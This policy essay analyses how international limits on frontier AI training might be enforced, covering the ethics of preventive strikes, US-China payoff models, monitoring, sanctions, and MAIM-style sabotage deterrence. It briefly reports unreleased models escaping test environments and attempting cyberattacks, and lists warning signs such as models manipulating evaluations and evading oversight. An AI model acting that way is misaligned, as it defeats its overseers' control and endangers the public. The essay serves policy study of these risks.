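Even a strike with a good expected outcome may wrong the people it kills. McMahan thinks people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, and that this responsibility comes in degrees. A director who knowingly runs a forbidden project despite strong evidence of danger bears a lot of responsibility. An engineer who believes the project is safe and legal bears much less, and a guard or cleaner may bear almost none, but bombing the site could kill them all.

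An agreement would affect the moral case for using force as well as the legal one. McMahan argues that an earlier offence can make a state liable to preventive attack if the offence is itself a possible cause for war and adds to the danger. His example is Iraq, if it had really kept weapons of mass destruction in breach of the 1991 ceasefire. A government that secretly broke a limit on AI training might also be liable, though it is debatable whether the breach alone would be grave enough. A state outside the agreement that trained a model openly would have broken no promise, so an attacker would have to show that the project was wrong for another reason, such as recklessness.

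McMahan's closest comparison for a danger that is nobody's fault is a child whose genes give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. It might be permissible to confine the child, but not to kill him if confinement would work. Confinement would still be an injustice to him, and society would owe him compensation. The equivalent for a lawful AI project would be to disable its chips with as little harm as possible and pay for them.

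Civilians who live or work near a data centre are not liable to be harmed in an attack on it. Rodin separates narrow proportionality, which limits the harm done to a wrongful attacker, from wide proportionality, which limits side effects on everyone else. Those side effects would include deaths nearby and the loss of any hospital or emergency services that relied on the data centre.

Choosing an empty building as the target reduces the risk of casualties but does not eliminate it. McMahan regards Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor as a strong candidate for legitimate prevention, partly because it took place on a Sunday, when the engineers were away. The raid is the standard example of a clean strike, and McMahan writes that it caused no casualties, but Fuhrmann counts 11 deaths.

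### Fairness and consent

A limit on AI would hurt some countries more than others, because the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. If the limit took effect now, American companies would keep their existing models, customers and expertise, while countries that had not trained any models would lose the chance to catch up. Using force to preserve that advantage would look like protecting a monopoly, whatever the attacker's motive.

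The leading states could answer part of this complaint by accepting the same cap, opening their own sites to inspection and giving other countries a say in the rules. These steps would not compensate a poor country for delayed medical or economic progress. If the danger is real, the restrictions protect that country too, and it may be fair to ask everyone to accept the delay, but if the danger is exaggerated, the poorest countries lose the most and gain no safety in return.

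Refusing to act can also expose people to harm. A project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone imposes 10,000 expected deaths on a country of 100 million people, even if that country has no AI industry and never agreed to the risk. Its citizens have a serious complaint against the developer, and perhaps against governments that could have stopped the project but didn't. To account for the harm inaction can cause, Buchanan and Keohane would penalise states that wrongly block an attack as well as states that wrongly launch one.

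But the same citizens have not consented to a nuclear war either. Most people also think killing someone is harder to justify than failing to prevent a death. So the lack of consent is a strong reason to regulate dangerous projects and to give bystander countries a voice, but it does not by itself show that bombing is permissible.

### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a broader case for prevention. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Cities would not survive long, because among billions of people a few would use it.

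The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its worst cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but if it is, he sees strong reasons for much better preventive policing and global governance.

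To show what that could involve, he describes a device that everyone would wear, with cameras and microphones, and software that would screen the recordings for signs of danger. He acknowledges that such a system could support a lasting tyranny. If it cut the yearly risk of devastation from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, the risk over a century would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent. But an added 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an equally bad tyranny would cancel that benefit.

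In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn of the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent catastrophe, and call for more democratic ways of judging such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the case for such measures, arguing that defences can be spread across society and that control at the source is not the only protection. Moreover, nobody can tell which discoveries will be catastrophic before they are made, so police who had to prevent them all would have to watch a great deal of harmless research.

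Bostrom's argument supports shared institutions more than strikes by a single state. McMahan observes that the law forbids individuals to use preventive violence partly because police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary. States have no such protection, and creating it would remove much of the case for acting alone. AI inspectors can currently monitor chips instead of people, which is far less intrusive. That will remain possible only while dangerous training needs more hardware than a household owns.

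## Incentives to join and penalties short of force

Force against an AI project is hard to justify, and against a nuclear power it could be suicidal. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on rewards and milder penalties. These must persuade governments to join an agreement and then ensure that they would lose more than they gain by cheating. How strong the rewards and penalties must be depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and how likely it thinks cheating is to be detected.

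### When restraint pays

Suppose the United States and China each choose between keeping to a limit and racing ahead. If both keep to the limit, each gets 5 units of value (the numbers here are invented). If only one races, it becomes dominant and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither dominates and each gets 4.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
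| **US races** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and each gets a payoff of 4, although each would get 5 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both governments believe that each racer adds a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing each country 40 units. The expected cost to each side is then 2 units with one racer and 4 with two. Racing alone is now worth 8 instead of 10, but that is still more than the 5 from keeping the agreement, so fear of catastrophe is not enough to sustain it.

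Monitoring changes the result. Say each side has an 80 per cent chance of spotting a violation early enough to start racing too, which leaves both with 4 − 4 = 0. A government that cheats can then expect

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.6.

| | China keeps to the limit | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the limit** | 5, 5 | −0.4, 1.6 |
| **US cheats** | 1.6, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Neither side can now gain by cheating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a side that holds back while the other races gets −0.4 instead of the 0 it would get by racing too. An agreement could therefore last once made, but two countries already racing would not reach one by default.

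If China thought racing was safe, the same monitoring would not be enough to deter cheating. China would expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 from cheating, slightly more than the 5 it would get by complying.

| What a government believes | Complies | Cheats without monitoring | Cheats with an 80% chance of being seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is safe | 5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Each racer adds a 5% risk of catastrophe | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

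With these payoffs, a government that fears racing complies if the chance of detection is above 38 per cent, while one that doubts the danger needs a chance above 83 per cent. Penalties and rewards can make the second government comply at a lower chance of detection. A sanction that takes away 1 unit whenever it is caught lowers its expected gain from cheating to 4.4, below the 5 it gets from membership. Raising the value of membership to 5.5 would also be enough to make it comply.

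Extreme fear creates a different problem, because a very frightened government would not punish cheating by joining the race. If it thinks each racer adds a 15 per cent risk, then on catching its rival it gets −6 by holding back and −8 by racing. A rival that knew the government would hold back could cheat openly and collect 10. The government would therefore need some penalty other than racing. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, that penalty would have to reduce the rival's payoff by more than 6.25 units, which is more than the agreement itself is worth.

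The table also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies when a pause leaves each side enough time to respond to cheating. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the spread of the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up. On those figures, the United States could stop and still have about a year to notice that China had not. It would have less time if China could maintain its speed through its own research or had already caught up. An American lead therefore makes stopping safer for the United States, but it also makes a freeze less attractive to China.

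### What members could gain or lose

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible, mostly one-sided deal in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. In return, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic growth they produce. MIRI's proposal would let members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work.

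Access to a cluster is a better incentive than a copy of a model, because the coalition can withdraw access from a member that cheats but cannot take back the weights. But members would depend on whoever runs the clusters. The American export control of June 2026, after which a developer withdrew its models from users worldwide, gave them reason to worry about this.

Cutting a country off from cloud services takes effect within days, while a chip embargo leaves its existing chips running. A cloud cutoff mainly threatens countries without frontier developers of their own. Some of them treat freely downloadable Chinese models as insurance against American pressure, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that Beijing could restrict future models too. Losing American cloud services would do little harm to China if it can run its own models on its own chips.

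Chips give the United States more leverage over China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains. In principle, the United States could approve more sales while China complied with an agreement and fewer if it did not.

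But withholding chips works slowly and incompletely. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that US chip controls raised Chinese developers' costs and the developers adapted by building models that need less computation. An embargo also cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

Broader sanctions on trade and finance would hurt more, though their record against nuclear programs suggests they deter new projects better than they stop existing ones. They would also be expensive for any country that imposed them on China or the United States.

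### Salib and Goldstein: throttling as a bargaining chip

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to secure a deal that binds both countries.

Suppose a freeze that preserved the American lead were worth only 3 to China in the payoff table, instead of 5. China would refuse, because it gets 4 if both sides race. The United States could improve its offer, for example by letting China narrow the gap before the freeze, or it could make refusal worse for China. If restrictions on chips and other trade cut China's payoff from racing to 2, China would prefer even the unequal freeze.

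The main objection is that China can restrict exports in return. Asia Society describes how Beijing's licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Rhodium Group, a research firm, sees Washington's 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again as an implicit acknowledgement that such pressure works. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* recounts that in autumn 2025 stalled trade talks cost American farmers billions of dollars in sales, while China's internet regulator told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Threatening to withhold chips is less effective if China is already turning them down.

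A defender of throttling could reply that rare earths do not give China more computing power. Retaliation makes throttling more harmful to the United States, but the gap in computing power remains 9 to 1 or more, and China still lacks the memory chips to close it quickly.

That reply has some force, but China would also have to believe that the throttling would end if it signed. This is doubtful, because Washington already restricts chips for competitive reasons. The proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell exports, for instance, offers China nothing in return for restraint. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites as evidence that it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects American policy to fall between transactional deals with China and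 robust controls. Controls of that kind might be too weak to frighten China into signing, and Washington might find them too entrenched to lift in exchange for a signature.

### Wagman: a pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China can cooperate on AI without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact covering only catastrophes that neither country wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their successors. The pact would leave out privacy, censorship and military use, on which the two countries are unlikely to agree soon.

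The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs. These could include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing use
- practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing

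If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the rational choice. In the invented example above, this required a 38 per cent chance of detection for a government that feared racing and an 83 per cent chance for one that did not.

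Most of these signs appear inside laboratories and are open to interpretation, which is an obvious weakness. One government may see "sophisticated manipulation" where another sees a software bug, and each would be judging its own companies. Wagman herself notes that placing independent evaluators inside companies, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, does not solve the problem between strategic rivals.

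The pact could partly answer this by tying the brake to signs outsiders can measure. Computing use is the best candidate, since inspectors could compare it with declared work. The other signs could then trigger questions and short pauses, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. These changes would make the pact easier to enforce but would also bring back the inspections and falling thresholds of the draft treaties. The pact's main advantage is political, because governments could sign it without first agreeing that AI development as a whole is too fast.

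### MIRI: making it costly to stay outside

A pact between the two leading countries would still leave others outside it. MIRI worries that if only some countries joined, the most careful would slow down while reckless ones carried on. Non-members could also attract researchers and host secret work for companies from member states. Developers in non-member countries could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety, which would give firms in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

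MIRI proposes rewarding countries that join. Richer members would offer access to computing clusters, give poorer members technical help, and share the costs of monitoring. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, so that small countries could join later at lower cost.

Countries that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If a country already had many chips, members could add sanctions and visa bans. "Do-not-assist" rules would forbid citizens of member states to fund, teach or take part in banned research anywhere, so moving abroad would not protect a researcher from arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

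MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a holdout, but both are discouraging, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody outside Iran knows where its enriched uranium is. MIRI could fairly reply that frontier chips are harder to make than enriched uranium. It argues that if China, the United States and their allies all joined, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips that non-parties already owned would gradually fail or become obsolete.

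Better training methods could more than offset that decline. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, a country with 1,000 H100s would have about 590 left after five years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, those 590 could do what about 143,000 can do today. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That estimate depends on the research ban working, because a non-party could also use methods that leaked from member states.

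This approach assumes that both leading AI countries join. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons, and import bans would be a small part of the problem.

### Could middle powers enforce anything?

The obvious candidates are the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies dominate essential steps in making chips. If one of these governments stopped its companies' exports, the halt could disrupt the supply of new frontier chips to both leaders.

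It could not enforce a training limit that way, because the chips already installed would keep running. At the rate assumed earlier, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 can perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations a year, roughly 19 times the loosest proposed cap. The government would also damage one of its most valuable companies, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. A joint boycott would spread the blame but would not affect the chips already installed.

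Middle powers have more realistic options. The European Union can bar a model from its market, and any country can refuse to rent computing power to a suspected violator. Neutral states could supply inspectors whom both leading powers would accept more readily than each other's. These measures would not stop a determined superpower, but they would make cheating more expensive and harder to deny.

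MIRI counts countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two leading AI powers because they control crucial links in the AI supply chain. Their best opportunity to bargain comes before an agreement exists. A registry that tracked chips from the factory would need their help, and they could withhold it until they received a vote on compliance findings, or until both leading powers opened their own data centres to inspection. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that whoever produces the frontier controls it. That is a fair description of the position of countries that only buy AI, but less so of those that supply the machines.

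### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said weaponisation and runaway AI were two risks that needed the leaders' attention, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The two presidents signed nothing on AI, and by September the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being delivered (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

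The Townhall columnist also describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with Salib and Goldstein's claim that China will resist a deal designed for a runner-up.

Chinese and US officials held the first AI dialogue in September, alongside trade talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then came to Washington, where the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. The White House version uses "Super Intelligence"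 where the Chinese one uses "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term. In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

A promise to exchange views places no limits on either side. Mills reported that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit. The incident channel could still be useful, because a future agreement would need a quick way to raise concerns and get answers. Analysts told CBS News that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

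The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. In a television interview after returning home, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, AsiaOne reported. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,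 tech disputes linger* (2026).

Judging by their public statements, Trump is closer than Xi to the doubter in the payoff table, although American debate usually treats China as the likely cheat. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Xi told Trump in September that their countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026).

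Xi's words do not amount to support for a cap either. China backs a role for the UN in AI governance and is also building its own institution. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that a July 2026 conference recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The same conference endorsed international open-source development, which would be hard to combine with a strict limit because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published.

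The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian gives a clearer idea of what Beijing might accept. The American analyst Kyle Chan proposes shared safety guidelines, an exchange of information about malicious users, and emergency hotlines (Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*). Responding to Chan, Qi says he thinks such cooperation is feasible if it deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and leaves room for economic development. Wagman's pact fits the first two conditions. The third would count against a general ban on large training runs, which Qi would probably regard as a broad limit on capability.

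Most outside commentators expected any agreement between the United States and China to be narrow. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement of any kind. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

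### Companies and voters

Some of the pressure for limits comes from the companies they would bind. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Salib and Goldstein recount that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. These calls came after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

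Amodei proposed action within companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Wagman calls the last step by far the hardest and thinks the first two may depend on it. In November he also proposed American legislation that would let the government block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His suspicion is reasonable, since licensing rules can protect established companies from new competitors, and a freeze would preserve the leaders' position. Wagman partly shares this suspicion but says that events in September, including a safety resignation at Anthropic, made the companies' concern much harder to dismiss. A company's motives also matter less if the limit is a number that applies to everyone and outsiders check compliance.

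American voters seem more willing than their government to slow AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. The question did not mention China, a treaty or higher prices, any of which could have changed the answers. It was also about safety rules in general, and many people who want those might oppose switching off services they use every day.

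## Threats of sabotage and military strikes

A government can refuse every reward for stopping, endure every sanction and keep training dangerous AI. Other governments must then accept the result or damage the project. If they threaten this early and convincingly enough, they may deter the government and never have to carry out the threat. But most of the attacks they could threaten would be hard to justify legally or ethically, and some could start a nuclear war.

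### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time.

The argument that states would sabotage or attack a rival's AI project starts from what they would fear. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might find a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, and could then dictate terms to them. If it lost control of the system, those countries would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

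Rival governments could also stop a dangerous AI project fairly easily, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to start it.

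Under the proposal, rivals would escalate in steps, and the side being targeted can back down at any of them. Rivals would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, which includes stealing a model's weights. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres or power plants, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

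Hendrycks and colleagues recommend MAIM, but they also think the threat it describes already exists and governments only have to recognise it. Events since March 2025 give this claim little support. Developers have kept building larger sites, and the largest, Colossus 2, is in Memphis rather than somewhere remote, so its owner does not seem to have planned for an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why states had not begun to threaten or sabotage each other's projects. A defender of MAIM could answer that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke them.

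Even if the standoff arises by itself, states have to maintain it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to avoid fortifying their data centres, build them far from cities, explain what would provoke a response and open their AI projects to inspection. They expect the standoff to provide time for verification, not to last indefinitely. Sabotage could then serve as the penalty for breaking a formal agreement, which they think would be ineffective without a threat of force.

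### What a deterrent threat needs

*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions, drawing on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND. Three concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to explain where the line is and tell when someone crosses it. That state must also be able to carry out its threat and appear willing to do so. Finally, the threatened harm must exceed the rival's expected gain, and the rival's leaders must care about harms and benefits.

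A threat must also come with assurances, because a government that expects its rivals to attack or overtake it even after it stops has no reason to stop. These assurances matter as much as the threat, though Abecassis mentions them only as a subject for further research.

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that even a successful project would leave it worse off. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, and attacking unrelated industries is a form of punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but it has to be nearly certain to work when the rival stands to gain a great deal.

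### A line both sides can see

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the danger with the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster than it is now, a decade of progress would take a year.

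MIRI objects that this line comes about as late as possible, when a rival may already have the systems it needs. A rival can also easily approach the line gradually, which critics call salami slicing. AI already does part of the work at the leading companies, and its share may keep rising without any single step that would justify an attack.

Detecting when a rival has crossed the line is even harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong, cheaply trained model. Development is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying may also provoke the other side, which can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor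 its progress or copy it.

Errors in either direction would be dangerous. Washington might mistake a new Chinese cloud service for a superintelligence project, sabotage it, and provoke retaliation, or it might miss a real project and fail to respond. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and decides to attack first.

Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot yet detect. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but that would be coercion on a much larger scale.

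A limit on computing would avoid part of the problem. Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Inspectors can check this more easily than they can judge whether research has become fully automated, but the limit would also mean giving up some useful AI.

### What destroying hardware achieves

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raise another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and try to answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or the sabotage succeeds, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

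A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose finishing a project costs 1 unit and success is worth 10. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, the government can expect to gain

(1 − *q*) × 10 − 1,

which is positive until *q* reaches 90 per cent. If success were worth 100 units, sabotage would have to work 99 per cent of the time. A leader who hates losing a large investment might give up sooner, while one who fears domination by a rival might continue against even worse odds.

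MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go, so they can often return to a version from before the attack. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran reached only about 11 per cent of its possible targets. In war games that Abecassis had seen, both sides sabotaged each other but kept advancing, only more slowly. If a project lost one month's progress in every four to sabotage, nine months of work would take a year.

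Bombing would destroy more hardware, but a large country's AI chips are spread across many sites. If the United States holds three-quarters of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and each matches an H100, it has the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s. Destroying Colossus 2 would remove about a tenth of that. The next table shows how soon the chips that survived a larger attack could together exceed two of the proposed caps.

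| Share of chips destroyed | H100s left | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti's and Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| 99% | 150,000 | 4.6 hours | 6 months |
| 99.9% | 15,000 | 46 hours | 5 years |

The surviving chips would be slower because they would be scattered, but no plausible attack could enforce the stricter cap on a country of this size. An attacker that only wanted to match its rival's computing power would need to destroy less. The United States has at least five times as much computing power as China, so China would have to destroy at least four-fifths of the American total to reach parity.

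The victim could also rebuild. Broadcom alone ships more computing capacity in a quarter than Colossus 2 contains, although new buildings and power connections would take longer. Meanwhile, better methods would make up for some of the loss. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a laboratory that lost two-thirds of its chips could do as much a year later as before the attack.

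Destroying the hardware may achieve very little once training is over. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so they fit on a few ordinary disks or in the memory of about 25 H100s. If anyone has moved a copy abroad, the model survives the loss of the data centre that produced it. Researchers also remember their methods, and spies may have passed them to another country.

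One participant in the MAIM debate, commenting on a critique of the proposal, argued that stealing a model's weights is itself a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between rivals. That makes sense if the fear is domination by one country. If the fear is loss of control, theft makes that danger worse, because a second government then has the dangerous model and it is harder to stop.

### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

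Both sides attacked data centres in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Washington Times (2026) reports that early in the war, forces also struck a data centre that handled banking transactions, reportedly the main means of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The Revolutionary Guard reportedly threatened to hit Stargate, an AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. This was deterrence by punishment, meant to protect the grid rather than to limit AI.

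These attacks show that a regional power can reach large commercial data centres and is willing to hit them, but they are weak evidence about how a frontier laboratory would recover. A bank or a cloud customer can often restart if a copy of its data survives elsewhere. A laboratory could restore a saved model in the same way, but it would also need another cluster large enough to continue training. Ukraine's drone attacks on Yandex do not settle how a laboratory would recover either.

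The Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy, notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be on home soil, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Attacking an American-owned site in the Gulf would be serious, but bombing one in Tennessee would be more so, because it would be an attack on the American homeland.

### Who would carry out the threat

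A government that could wreck a foreign AI project may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose a rival government thinks nuclear war would be twice as bad as American domination, and that sabotage would cut the chance of domination from 30 to 20 per cent. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If it would merely delay the American project and cut the chance of domination by 2 points, the limit falls to 1 point. Doubts about whether sabotage would work are therefore also reasons to doubt that anyone would try it.

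The target may misread a limited attack. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American general, has called data "a strategic asset" because data centres will help to connect the Pentagon's weapons. An attack on a data centre that served both an AI laboratory and the armed forces could look like the start of a campaign to blind the military, and the victim might respond before it knew whether the attack was limited.

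Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the case in which the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack. He breaks MAIM into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
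- If so, China will take action that delays American development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying the three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the last two are not independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The 25 per cent is also for a modest result, since Delaney counts a six-month delay as enough.

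Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot hope to catch up in AI. A deal between the United States and China would not remove the threat from Russia.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) also doubts that either leading power would go to war over its rival's apparently harmless research. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also leaves them unprepared for a system that escapes control. The paper does not rule war out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

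### Making restraint worth it

A threat of sabotage deters a government more easily if the government is also assured that it will benefit from stopping. In the earlier calculation, a government that stopped got nothing, and sabotage had to work 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If stopping brought it 2 units, for example because its rival stopped as well, sabotage would have to work only 70 per cent of the time. But the government must believe that it will receive the benefit, and it has reason for doubt because Libya's leader was overthrown and killed after he gave up his weapons programmes.

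The leading state could also make rivals less desperate by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and gives two reasons its promises would be hard to believe. First, breaking a promise that would hurt the country today may do it little harm once it is overwhelmingly powerful. Second, its leaders may be replaced, or they may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

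Patell and Guest suggest combining measures such as public commitments, limits on how the government may use AI, and instructions to the AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. The strongest measures would make aggression difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that does not exist.

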